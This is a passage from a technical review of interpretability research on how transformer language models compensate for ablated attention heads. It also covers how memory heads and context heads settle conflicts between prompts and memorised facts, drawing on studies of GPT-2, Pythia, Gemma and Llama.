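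The two flat backups are a more serious gap. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, whereas this experiment left head 10.0 free to respond. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 might start to contribute only when head 10.0 is also missing, which would be closer to triggered compensation. Their flatness also depends on the convention for measuring contributions. Under the one used for the true/false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, though the lines predicted new doses less accurately.

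### Telling a counterweight from a switch

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the same heads as dormant backups that become active when the name movers are removed. Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Whether the heads act as a counterweight or a switch, they would contribute more once the name movers are gone, and freezing them at their intact output would then lower the margin. Removing both groups of heads can also do more damage than the two separate removals added together. Damage to unrelated heads need not affect the backups under either account, because even a counterweight responds only to its inputs.

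The difference appears between the intact and ablated states, and above the normal signal. Suppose a counterweight has an own value of 1 and a slope of −1. Compare it with a backup that adds 1 logit whenever the dose falls below 0.25 and otherwise adds nothing:

| Dose | Counterweight's contribution | Switch's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
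| 0 (neutral) | 1 | 1 |

An ablation study that measures only doses of 1 and 0 would get identical results for the switch and the counterweight. At a dose of 0.5, the counterweight makes up half the difference, while the switch does not respond. At 1.5, where the earlier signal is stronger than usual, the counterweight pushes the other way and the switch still does nothing.

The existing evidence favours a gradual response for most of the known backups. For the seven heads that follow the law, lines fitted to the main doses predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, scaling down the name movers' output also gradually increased the backups' importance. However, Ahmad and colleagues didn't test doses above 1, and their smallest reduction halved the signal. They could therefore have missed a head that didn't respond to slight weakening but whose response grew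 smoothly with larger losses.

Some of the disagreement is about words, because the same backup can be both dormant and always coupled to the primary heads. In the toy model from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup contributes $(1 - q)\,a_b$, where $q$ is 1 with the primary heads present and 0 without them. If $q$ can also take values in between and $a_b$ stays at 1, the contribution is $1 - q$, a straight line that matches the counterweight in the table. This backup is dormant in the intact model, where it contributes zero, but the coupling is always in place because any weakening of the primary heads changes the backup's contribution.

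Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out what they call genuine gating, in which a component's slope is also zero in the intact model and the component becomes active only after ablation. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are natural candidates. One could test this directly by reducing the signals of all three name movers together in small steps and looking for a point at which either head begins to respond.

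A related test in models with two core neurons gave an ambiguous result. If later directions responded independently to each neuron, swapping both should produce the sum of the two separate responses. In Mistral, the joint response was larger than the sum at low doses, as expected from a backup that responds mainly when both neurons fail. Ahmad and colleagues instead suggest that when they swap only one neuron, the other carries part of the signal. In Gemma, the joint response to a full swap was slightly smaller than the sum (0.43 logits compared with 0.47), so the excess isn't general.

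### How much of a model opposes its own prediction

It is more plausible that compensation is always running if intact models already contain a lot of opposition that ablation could release. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured this opposition in 18 models, 12 of them trained by other groups. For each prediction, Oskin calculated how much every neuron and every small channel within the attention heads contributed directly to the predicted token's logit, then added up the positive and negative contributions separately.

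The negative total was a median of seven times the net contribution. For a net contribution of 1 logit, that means about 8 logits for the token and 7 against it. In Oskin's main model, a 12-layer network with the design of GPT-2 small, the ratio was twenty to one. These ratios compare the opposition with what remains after cancellation. The paper's abstract instead compares it with the "mass carrying" the token, and Ahmad and colleagues repeat this wording, but a token whose opposition was seven times its support would have a strongly negative total.

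Oskin also found self-repair in the main model. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of what their direct contributions implied. These figures are based on the token's own logit, so they include repair by normalisation.

A large amount of opposition doesn't show that it causes the repair. Oskin measured the level of each contribution in the intact model, while Ahmad and colleagues measured how contributions change with a particular signal. A neuron that subtracts 1 logit whatever the earlier components do adds to Oskin's total but restores nothing after an ablation. Another of Oskin's results is more relevant to the claim about standing coupling. About three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives. That part of the output must change in proportion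 to any change upstream, without a trigger, but it could either restore a lost signal or reduce it further.

The opposition also doesn't seem to come from a dedicated mechanism for rejecting the losing answer. Oskin compared pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead the model to confidently predict different tokens. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token in a given passage still received positive net support, but less than the winner. Removing the eight components that most supported the winner changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight that most opposed the loser made it win in only 8% to 26%, and Oskin reports that the same would happen for any other token.

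## One memory head and one context head in Pythia-1.4b

Most experiments on compensation use prompts that don't contradict anything the model learned in training. In work published in December 2023, Yu and colleagues tested such a conflict by telling Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, that a country's capital was some other city, then asking it for the capital. The model repeated the false capital 26% of the time, which rose to 86.2% when they reversed the output of one attention head.

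Yu and colleagues say this head "primarily controls the use of memorized information". The experiment is good evidence that the head can control the answer on this task, but much weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it to recall capitals. This is because reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it, and they didn't measure how the rest of the model responded.

### How they chose the heads

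The full data set has 62,992 prompts, each pairing a country with a wrong capital. Without any intervention, the model gave the memorised capital on 43% of them, the prompt's capital on 26%, and neither on 31%. The model was more likely to give the memorised answer when the country or the false capital appeared more often in the training data. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in nine other Pythia and GPT-2 models.

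To find the heads, they sampled 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from context, spread evenly over ten frequency bands. For each head, they calculated the direct effect on the difference between the two answers,

$$d_h = w_{\text{Warsaw}} \cdot C_h - w_{\text{London}} \cdot C_h,$$

where $C_h$ is the head's output and $w_t$ is the direction that belongs to token $t$. A head with a positive value is a candidate memory head, and one with a negative value is a candidate context head. The values varied from one batch of five prompts to the next, but several heads consistently favoured the same kind of answer.

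Later heads can erase the output of a head with a large direct effect, as *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* reports for a four-layer model. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues added a second step in which they rescaled each candidate head on the same 200 prompts and kept the one that changed the most answers in the intended direction. This doesn't show that the other candidates were ineffective.

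The memory head they chose was 15.7 (layer 15, head 7). The context head is less clear, because it is given as 19.14 in the intervention plots, 19.12 in an appendix table, and 19.4 in the analysis of the head's weights. The results most likely belong to 19.14. If the other numbers are not misprints, they analysed the weights of a different head from the one they rescaled.

### What happened when they reversed the memory head

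Yu and colleagues multiplied the memory head's value vectors by a factor $\alpha$ of −0.7. Over all 62,992 prompts, context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. On the 100 tuning prompts that the model had first answered from memory, a similar share of answers, 86%, switched to the false capital. The chosen head and factor therefore worked beyond the tuning prompts.

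The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 88%, also for scaling a single head, but the text doesn't link it to a particular model or head. It may come from Pythia-2.8b or GPT-2 XL, the other two models with rescaled heads. The figure for head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b on the full set is 86.2%.

Context answers rose by about 60 percentage points, but memorised answers fell by only 39. The other 21 points came from prompts on which the model had previously named neither capital, so about a third of the gain didn't involve a context answer replacing a memorised one.

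In one example, the prompt gave the capital of Antigua and Barbuda as Tirana, and the model answered "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". In 77% of the answers that named neither capital, the model simply repeated the country's name like this. Reversing the head changed 83% of those answers. (The paper says they changed to the memorised capital, but this must be a slip. They would make up about 20% of all answers, and only 4% were memorised after the reversal.)

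The reversal also changed how the model worded its answers. Before the reversal, 7,961 answers began by copying the start of the prompt's false statement, "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92% of those ended in the false capital. That 92% makes up about 52,800 of the roughly 54,300 context answers.

This suggests a different explanation, that reversing head 15.7 may change the answer mainly by making the model start to copy a sentence from its prompt, several words before it names a city. Once the model has started, induction heads continue the repetition, which produces the false capital. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy it, but they say that this needs more experiments. To test this, one could start the answer with "The capital of Poland is" in both runs, so that only the city could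 differ.

They also found that training frequency no longer affected the answer after the reversal. We would expect this if the head carried the memory whose strength depends on frequency. But the model now gives the context answer on 86% of prompts, which leaves little room for frequency to make a difference, so the result is also compatible with other roles for the head.

### Removing a head and reversing it

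A head's output at position $i$ is a mixture of value vectors $v_j$ from the positions it attends to, weighted by its attention $A_{ij}$ and converted by an output matrix $W_O$. If a researcher multiplies every value vector by $\alpha$, the whole output is multiplied by $\alpha$:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(\alpha v_j)\,W_O = \alpha \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j\,W_O = \alpha\, C_h.$$

This assumes that Yu and colleagues scaled the head at every position. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce and reconcile several experiments on memory and context. They note that Yu and colleagues don't specify the positions, but infer from the results that the scaling applied to every position.

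A factor of 0 is zero ablation. At $\alpha = -0.7$, the head adds 70% of its usual output with the opposite sign, so a head that normally raises the logit of the memorised answer, Warsaw, relative to London's now lowers it. If the head's direct effect on Warsaw's lead is $d$, removing the head takes away $d$, while reversing it at this strength takes away $1.7d$.

The two interventions can therefore give different answers. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to Warsaw's lead over London in three imaginary models:

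| Rest of the model | Lead at $\alpha = 1$ | Lead at $\alpha = 0$ | Lead at $\alpha = -0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| A second head also adds 2, and everything else subtracts 1 | +3 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Subtracts 1, and later parts restore 60% of any change | +1 | +0.2 | −0.36 |

Reversing the head changes the answer to London in all three models. Removing it does so only in the first, where the memorised answer depends on that head. In the second model, reversing either of the two heads would make it look like the only memory head, although the model can do without one of them. In the third, the model compensates for most of the change, but the reversal is large enough to outweigh the compensation.

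Yu and colleagues tried a range of factors on the tuning prompts, but the text gives results only for the best one, and their runs on the full set used only the chosen factors. They chose −0.7 because it worked best, so removal, which is a factor of zero, can't have worked better by their criterion. How much worse it worked matters, because the model would resemble the first one in the table if most answers had already switched at zero, and would be more like the second or third if they switched only once the factor was negative.

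Their appendix gives some indirect evidence from the other models, in plots that label the memory head's factor as −2.8 in Pythia-2.8b and −6.8 in GPT-2 XL. At −6.8, the head works against the memorised answer with almost seven times its normal strength, which has little to do with what happens when the head is missing. The labels may be unreliable, because the matching plot for head 15.7 gives −1.5 instead of −0.7. But all these factors are negative, so none of the interventions simply removes the head. They may also push the head's output outside its normal range, where Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight-line law for compensation stops holding.

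Campregher and colleagues do give figures for $\alpha = 0$ in a related experiment on GPT-2 small. They used 10,000 prompts that contained a false statement, and rescaled only the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 paid to the false answer. The model gave the true answer 412 times with the heads unchanged, 65 times at $\alpha = 0$ and 5,274 times at $\alpha = 10$. Blocking the attention removed most of the true answers, but they were so rare to begin with that this changed only 3.5% of all answers, whereas strengthening the attention changed almost half. When an effect is measured by counting answers, its size therefore depends heavily on the direction of the intervention and on which answer the model already gave more often.

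### A second memory head

In another sample of prompts, Yu and colleagues found that head 11.11 of Pythia-1.4b had a similar effect to head 15.7. They put this result in an appendix because head 11.11 was harder to interpret, but it is the paper's most direct evidence of redundancy, since it shows that head 15.7 isn't the only head that can control the answer.

Head 11.11 comes four layers before head 15.7, so it might pass on information about the country that head 15.7 uses to promote the capital. Removing either head would then interrupt the same process. Alternatively, each head might promote the memorised capital independently, in which case one could compensate for the loss of the other. Rescaling the heads one at a time gives similar results in both cases, so Yu and colleagues would have had to rescale both together to tell which explanation is right.

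In their heat maps for 20 individual prompts, more heads also strongly favour the memorised answer than strongly favour the context answer, and these heads differ from prompt to prompt. The maps show only direct effects, so some of these heads may make no difference to the answer. Still, the maps suggest that several heads usually support the memorised answer at once.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports similar evidence from GPT-2 small, where at least two heads help to recall capitals. Head 9.8 can map some countries to their capitals using its weights alone, and is active mainly on prompts about countries. Head 10.0 lacks this ability and is active on many tasks, including some that depend entirely on the prompt. It is also one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues found, so the same head can help to recall a capital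 in one task and copy a name in another.

*Summing Up the Facts* claims more generally that models recall facts through four independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. Each contribution may be too small to produce the right answer alone. If this is true of capitals in Pythia-1.4b, no single head could be the memory process. One head could still control the answer, because a large enough contribution, when reversed, can outweigh all the others.

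### The weaker interventions

Yu and colleagues also strengthened the context head. This raised the share of context answers by 12 percentage points, to about 38%, and lowered the share of memorised answers by about 20 points, so the share of answers that named neither capital must have grown by about 8 points. When the false capital was a city that appears often in the training data, strengthening the head hardly increased the number of context answers.

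The difference between the two heads looks even larger given the sizes of the interventions. The appendix labels the context head's factor as 10, which means adding nine times the head's normal output. Reversing the memory head changed its output by only 1.7 times the normal amount but had five times the effect on context answers.

Memory may depend on one head while copying from the prompt is spread over many. Such redundancy would explain why one context head matters so little, but compensation could produce the same result. For example, copy suppression heads would partly cancel a stronger signal for "London". A tenfold increase could also disrupt the later layers, which would fit the rise in answers that named neither capital.

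Restoring memorised answers was harder still. Strengthening the memory head raised their share from 43% to only 50%, and reversing the context head gave a similarly small gain. Campregher and colleagues write that strengthening the memory head never raised the share of factual answers above 20%. They probably mean the tuning prompts that the model had first answered from context, since 43% of answers on the full set were memorised before any intervention.

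Yu and colleagues suggest that rescaling attention may not be enough because facts learned in training are linked to the MLP layers. If those layers haven't supplied the capital, a stronger attention head has nothing to retrieve. Alternatively, later parts of the model may oppose the extra signal. The experiment doesn't directly support either explanation, but both could be true of a head that is essential to recall, so the weak result isn't evidence that head 15.7 plays no part in recall. It does show that control in one direction doesn't imply control in the other.

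### Does the head recall the capital or suppress copying?

To find out what head 15.7 does, Yu and colleagues examined its weights. The product of a head's value and output matrices, called the OV matrix, determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. They used singular value decomposition to split this matrix into directions ordered by strength, then looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to each direction. Many of head 15.7's directions correspond to places, a pattern the context head did not show. The token list for one direction includes "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta", and the list for another includes "Greece" and "Athens".

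They conclude that head 15.7 deals with geography rather than truthfulness in general. This is reasonable, but the lists don't show whether the head raises or lowers the logits of these words. The decomposition pairs each output direction with an input direction, and reversing the sign of both leaves the matrix unchanged. A head that lowers the logits of place names could therefore produce the same lists as one that raises them. Readable lists also aren't necessary for a head to control this task, since head 11.11 had a similar effect on the answers without them.

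The ranking by direct effect has the same ambiguity. The difference $d_h$ is positive if a head raises Warsaw's logit or lowers London's. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the true answer when the prompt contains a false one. Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one and strengthened the two heads again. If the heads recalled facts, or suppressed only false answers, the model should have continued to answer correctly. Instead, correct answers fell below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. The heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, as McDougall and colleagues had found for head 10.7.

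If head 15.7 also suppressed copying, reversing it would promote copying. The model would then give more context answers and repeat more of the prompt's wording, and it did both. Strengthening the head would discourage "London" without supplying "Warsaw", which fits the small gain in memorised answers. Campregher and colleagues cite the weak effect of strengthening as one reason to consider this explanation, but they did not test Pythia-1.4b. The results also fit a recall head, so telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the logits of "Warsaw" and "London" separately.

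As a control, Campregher and colleagues also rescaled random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small. At factors up to 10, the model mostly kept repeating the false answer, so their result depended on which heads they had chosen. The same control in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b would show whether reversing almost any head there makes the model copy more.

### Beyond capital cities

Yu and colleagues tested the same heads and factors, without retuning, on CounterFact, which covers companies, professions and other subjects as well as places. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly without the false statement. Reversing the memory head, which had earlier produced more context answers, now made both context and memorised answers less common, and the model gave more answers that matched neither.

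They attribute this to the head's specialisation in geography, and note that the answers in CounterFact are more varied. The result is strong evidence against treating head 15.7 as a general memory process, but it doesn't show whether the head recalls capitals, since a head could do only that. The rise in other answers also suggests that reversal can disrupt the model on prompts where the head has a different role or none. Such disruption is a less plausible explanation for the capitals result, where the share of answers that named neither city fell from 31% to about 10%.

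Yu and colleagues say that their templated data on countries and capitals doesn't support general statements about what a head does in other contexts, and that many components could probably play this role in other tasks. They present the method as a proof of concept for steering a model while it runs. Steering requires only that changing the head produces the intended answer, even if the head doesn't normally recall the capital. A later paper, *Taming knowledge conflicts in language models*, reports that highly influential heads contribute to both memory and context, which calls the labels "memory head" and "context head" into question.

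### Whether other parts compensated

The experiment can't show how much the rest of the model compensated for the change. Measuring self-repair requires the change in the logits, but Yu and colleagues report only the share of prompts on which each answer won. The same 86.2% could result if nothing compensated for the change to the head, or if reversing the head overwhelmed strong compensation.

Compensation may matter in this model, because in Gupta and colleagues' tests on the name task, its other heads made up for almost the entire loss of the name-retrieving heads. If the same happened with head 15.7, removing it would leave almost every answer the same. Reversing it could still change most of them, provided that the other heads couldn't make up for the larger change. The result for names may not carry over to memorised capitals, because both names were in the prompt. But it shows that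 measuring the effect of reversing a head can't replace measuring the effect of removing it.

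## Heads whose role changes from prompt to prompt

Yu and colleagues used questions about capitals to identify a memory head and a context head, and rescaled one head at a time. Later studies covered more heads, models and kinds of prompt. Removing many heads at once controlled the answer much more strongly than rescaling one, which seemed to support the two labels. But changing the wording of the conflict reversed the effects of some heads, and in GPT-2 small the heads that most favoured the memorised answer did not recall it.

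### Pruning many heads at once

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied eight models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. They kept questions about capitals that a model answered correctly without added context, then put a false statement in front of each. They scored heads with the substitution method that Wang and colleagues had used to find the name movers. To score a context head, they replaced its output with its output from a run in which a placeholder replaced the false capital.

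The head's score is the fall in the false capital's lead:

$$S_h = \left[P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Warsaw})\right]_{\text{normal}} - \left[P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Warsaw})\right]_{\text{patched}}.$$

For memory heads, they replaced the country's name instead and measured Warsaw's lead over London. They then zero-ablated, or "pruned", the heads that most reduced the lead of the answer they wanted. Removing 5% of heads, which is 60 of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

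The table shows how often some of the models gave each answer, in percent, before pruning and after pruning in favour of that answer:

| Model | Memorised answer, before | After | Prompt's answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7 | 95.0 | 40.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
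| Llama 2 13B | 60.6 | 86.3 | 39.4 | 92.1 |
| Average of all eight | 49.7 | 93.7 | 50.3 | 88.8 |

Yu and colleagues had raised the rate of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The studies used different models and prompts, but the contrast fits the idea that many heads copy from the prompt, so that changing one has little effect.

The results also give a rough upper limit on compensation. Jin and colleagues held the other heads fixed while scoring each one, so a dormant backup would have scored near zero and would not have been pruned. Any such backups could then become active once the pruned heads were gone, but they rarely preserved the original answer. They may still have restored part of its logit, but a count of answers would not show this.

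Jin and colleagues chose the heads using prompts about capitals and tested them on other relations. The results were more mixed than their conclusion that they had found "universal memory heads and context heads" suggests. Pruning raised memorised answers about official languages from 42.2% to 74.4% in GPT-2 XL, but memorised answers about which country a city is in rose only from 41.3% to 41.8% in Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 2 13B, memorised answers about continents rose from 5.6% to 11.9%, while answers that matched neither source rose from about 1% to 43%, so pruning mostly disrupted the model in that case.

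The scores could also have missed heads that serve both functions. Each score measures a difference between two answers, so a head that raises both equally gets a score of zero and looks irrelevant. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they identified may have other functions.

### A memorised answer copied from the prompt

A model can give the memorised answer without recalling it. Jin and colleagues showed this by putting both a true and a false statement about a capital in the prompt, and GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time.

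To see where this answer came from, the researchers blocked the last position's attention to different parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time. The model had drawn the true capital from the country's name when the prompt contained only a false statement, but it copied the capital from the true statement when both were present.

A researcher who saw only the answer would attribute it to memory in both cases, but ablating the heads that recall a capital might have little effect in the second case. Memory may still have helped the model choose which statement to copy. Jin and colleagues suggest that attention layers contain a mechanism for making this choice. But the true statement comes first in their template, so a preference for the first statement could produce the same result. Reversing the order would test for that preference.

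The blocking experiments also showed redundancy within the ordinary conflict prompts, which name the country twice. The last position drew memorised information from the mention in the false statement and, to a lesser extent, from the mention in the question. Blocking access to one mention therefore leaves the other as a source of the same fact.

### Suppressing the rival answer

*Competition of Mechanisms* examined which answer each head promotes or suppresses. The team used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and projected the output of each layer and head onto the logits of the two competing answers, in this case Google and Apple. GPT-2 small gave the answer stated in the prompt in 96% of cases. That answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, and attention layers contributed more to its lead than MLP layers did.

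Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 were among those that most strongly promoted the prompt's answer. The first three are the name movers from the name task. Head 10.10 is one of their documented backups, but here it is among the main contributors even when no head is ablated. Head 10.0 also helps to recall capitals, so "context head" would be a poor permanent label for it.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, instead supplied 33% and 37% of all the head contributions that favoured the memorised answer over the prompt's. Both attended mainly to the false answer, "Google" in the example, and lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively. They did not promote the memorised answer, "Apple", whose logit from these heads was below the average for their layers. They favoured it by suppressing the false answer, which agrees with McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression.

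To test this, the team multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by 5, which raised the share of memorised answers in GPT-2 small from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. The team also ablated both heads in GPT-2 small, which reduced memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, a drop of about five sixths. Campregher and colleagues later got almost identical figures by blocking only the heads' attention to the false answer.

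Suppression explains only part of such a win. Lowering Google's logit by 2 makes the model answer "Apple" only if Apple's logit was already within 2 of Google's, and something else in the model has to raise it that far. The logits of both answers rose to around 15 by the last layer. The two suppressors can therefore determine the answer when the logits are close, even though other components recall the fact.

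This arrangement would probably distort an ablation study of the copying heads. If ablating them makes the negative heads suppress "Google" less, as Erramilli found for names, the copying heads will look less important than they are. *Competition of Mechanisms* doesn't measure whether this happens.

### Heads that switch sides

Strong evidence against fixed roles comes from *Taming knowledge conflicts in language models* (2025). The team built six sets of questions, on capitals, athletes, authors, languages, company founders and company headquarters. *Memory vs. Context?* refers to the collection as ParaConflict. Each question comes in three versions:

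- **No conflict:** the prompt contains only an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is".
- **One false sentence:** the prompt first gives the capital as Beijing.
- **A false paragraph:** several sentences describe Beijing as the heart of France before the question.

The team zero-ablated the attention layer, the MLP layer or both in each of the 26 layers of Gemma, an open model from 2024. Removing almost any of these components made the memorised answer less likely when the prompt contained no conflict, but more likely when it contained a false paragraph. Only six attention layers and one MLP layer had a positive effect in all three versions of the prompt.

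This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team measured probabilities. They had selected questions that the model answered correctly without a conflict, so the memorised answer's probability had little room to rise in that version. With a false paragraph, that probability was only about 0.03, so it had little room to fall. Random damage to the model could produce much of this pattern.

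The results for single heads are more convincing because they differ at the same starting point. The team took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after one false sentence, then removed each head from prompts with a false paragraph. The table gives the changes in probability:

| Head removed | Prompt's answer, one false sentence | Prompt's answer, false paragraph | Memorised answer, one false sentence | Memorised answer, false paragraph |
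|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

All four heads look like memory heads after one false sentence, because removing them helped the prompt's answer. The paper calls them "context heads" because it names heads after the answer that gains from their removal. After a false paragraph, heads 9.3 and 13.5 instead look like context heads in this report's sense.

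Even the first result only weakly supports the memory label. Removing head 8.0 raised the false capital's probability by 0.18 but lowered the true capital's by only 0.03. The other 0.15 came from tokens that were neither answer, so the head's main effect was to shift probability from the false capital to those other tokens rather than to the memorised capital.

The switch might also come from later parts of the model, because total effects include how later layers respond when a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 0.5 logits to Warsaw's lead in both versions. If later layers add back 0.2 after one false sentence, removing the head lowers the lead by 0.3. If they add back 0.7 after a false paragraph, removing it raises the lead by 0.2. The head's total effect would then change sign although its direct effect had not changed. Rushing and Nanda found such overcorrection on individual tokens,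 but the team didn't report the direct effects that would show whether it happened here.

*Memory vs. Context?* describes the heads as switching when the degree of conflict "changes slightly", but the prompts differ quite a lot. The paragraph is about 120 tokens long, repeats the false answer and adds an explicit question, and any of these changes could matter.

Heads can also change their effect outside knowledge conflicts. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that head 11.4 has a negative direct effect on the answer in two rule-following tasks. In a vocabulary task, however, removing the head lowered the logit of the correct antonym, so the head supported the answer there. This comparison mixes a direct effect with a total effect. But in the rule-following tasks, shuffling the content the head read while keeping its attention fixed weakened its direct effect, which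 suggests that what such a head writes depends heavily on what it reads.

### Two functions in one head

*Taming knowledge conflicts in language models* proposes that heads can switch roles because a single head can both use information from the prompt and recall facts stored in the model's weights. The paper calls this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. The team built a two-layer network, with one head per layer, that can both recall facts and copy from its prompt.

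The first head marks which token followed an earlier occurrence of the last word. The second head can attend to that token and copy it, or attend to the subject and recall its answer. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly it attends to each, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes each answer, the network copies when

$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

and recalls the fact when the inequality is reversed. The exponentials come from the softmax that turns attention scores into weights.

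For example, suppose $e^{C_1}$ is 6, $e^{C_2}$ is 3, and both writing strengths are 12, and ignore attention to other tokens. The second head puts two thirds of its attention on "London" and one third on "Poland", so it adds 8 logits to London and 4 to Warsaw. Removing the first head erases the mark on "London", so $e^{C_1}$ becomes $e^0 = 1$. The second head now puts three quarters of its attention on "Poland" and adds 3 logits to London and 9 to Warsaw.

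The second head is therefore a context head in the intact network and a memory head once the first is removed. Removing either head alone would reduce London's lead. Removing both would also remove the recalled fact, leaving neither answer with any support.

The team proves that gradient descent can produce such a shared head, but only for a one-layer network with simplified attention. This makes superposition plausible but does not show that heads 9.3 and 13.5 in Gemma work this way.

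An experiment on Gemma shows that the effects of removing different heads can counteract each other. Using the false paragraphs about capitals, the team ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memorised answer, then removed several together. The probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 without the top head and to 0.24 without the top three, but only to 0.14 without the top ten, although each of the other seven had seemed to oppose the memorised answer when removed alone.

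The paper compares this with the Hydra effect. Later components may have compensated for the ablated heads, or some of the ten heads may have begun to support the memorised answer once others were missing, as in the two-layer network. Zero-ablating ten heads could also simply have damaged the model. We can't distinguish these explanations from the probabilities alone.

### Running the model twice

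The team's method for controlling the answer, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), is meant to avoid this problem. It first uses only four examples to select heads that have the same effect in all three versions of the question. It then runs the prompt once without changes and saves the outputs of these heads. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, with a positive factor for some heads and a negative one for others.

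The two-layer example shows why the saved outputs help. In the second run, subtracting the first head's saved output cancels that head's contribution, and the second head then adds 3 logits to London and 9 to Warsaw. Subtracting the second head's saved output removes 8 logits from London and 4 from Warsaw, leaving London at −5 and Warsaw at +5. The network then gives the memorised answer, Warsaw, whereas deleting both heads in a single run leaves a tie.

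The team compared JuICE with Jin and colleagues' pruning and with a version of its own method that uses only one run. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on the six sets of questions:

| Model | Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma | Pruning | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | One run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
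| Gemma | Two runs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Pruning | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | One run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Two runs | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

With two runs, both models answered about as well after a false paragraph as they did without a conflict. So the memorised answer was still recoverable in prompts where the unmodified models almost never gave it.

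Pruning made Gemma worse even when there was no conflict. If the pruned heads only copied from the prompt, removing them should not have affected those answers. They probably also helped with recall, although zero ablation can disrupt later layers regardless of what a head does. The same pruning method hardly affected Llama 2 7B without a conflict, so models may differ in how much copying and recall share heads.

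A few heads may have stable effects on the outcome while others switch roles. JuICE depends on finding heads with consistent effects, and heads chosen using only prompts about capitals also worked on prompts about athletes, authors and companies. A stable effect doesn't mean that a head performs only one function.

The team also tested conflicts between an instruction and a memorised phrase, using the MemoTrap data set. One prompt asks for a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early", but the model has learned to complete the phrase with "never". On such proverbs, Gemma followed the instruction 26.5% of the time without intervention, 57.8% after pruning and 74.6% with two runs. Changing several heads together can help an instruction override a trained response, but these figures don't show which heads normally determine the outcome.

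### Sensitivity to wording

Two studies from 2026 cover newer models. *Memory vs. Context?* repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. It did not intervene on any heads, but its results show that the outcome can be unstable.

Changing only the wording of the question altered the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B (the paper's abstract gives 80 as the maximum). When the researchers inserted 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of context answers in Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. The same text reduced that share in some other models, by as much as 38.8 points in Ministral-3.

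These results make it harder to compare a false sentence with a false paragraph. A false paragraph increased the probability of the prompt's answer in all 31 models, but it also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can change the answer. Researchers would need a control with unrelated text of the same length to find out why heads 9.3 and 13.5 switched in Gemma.

The study also found that some apparent overrides involve no conflict. When the prompt named the wrong author for a book, smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models almost never gave the correct one, but they couldn't give it without the false statement either. For capitals and official languages, models above about 1.4 billion parameters could usually give the correct answer when the prompt contained no false statement.

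The evidence on commercial models is only behavioural. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models through their public interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a false statement 99.1% of the time when the statement came with the question, but 85.1% of the time when the model had already given its own answer. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 98.4% and 84.0%. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced acceptance from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

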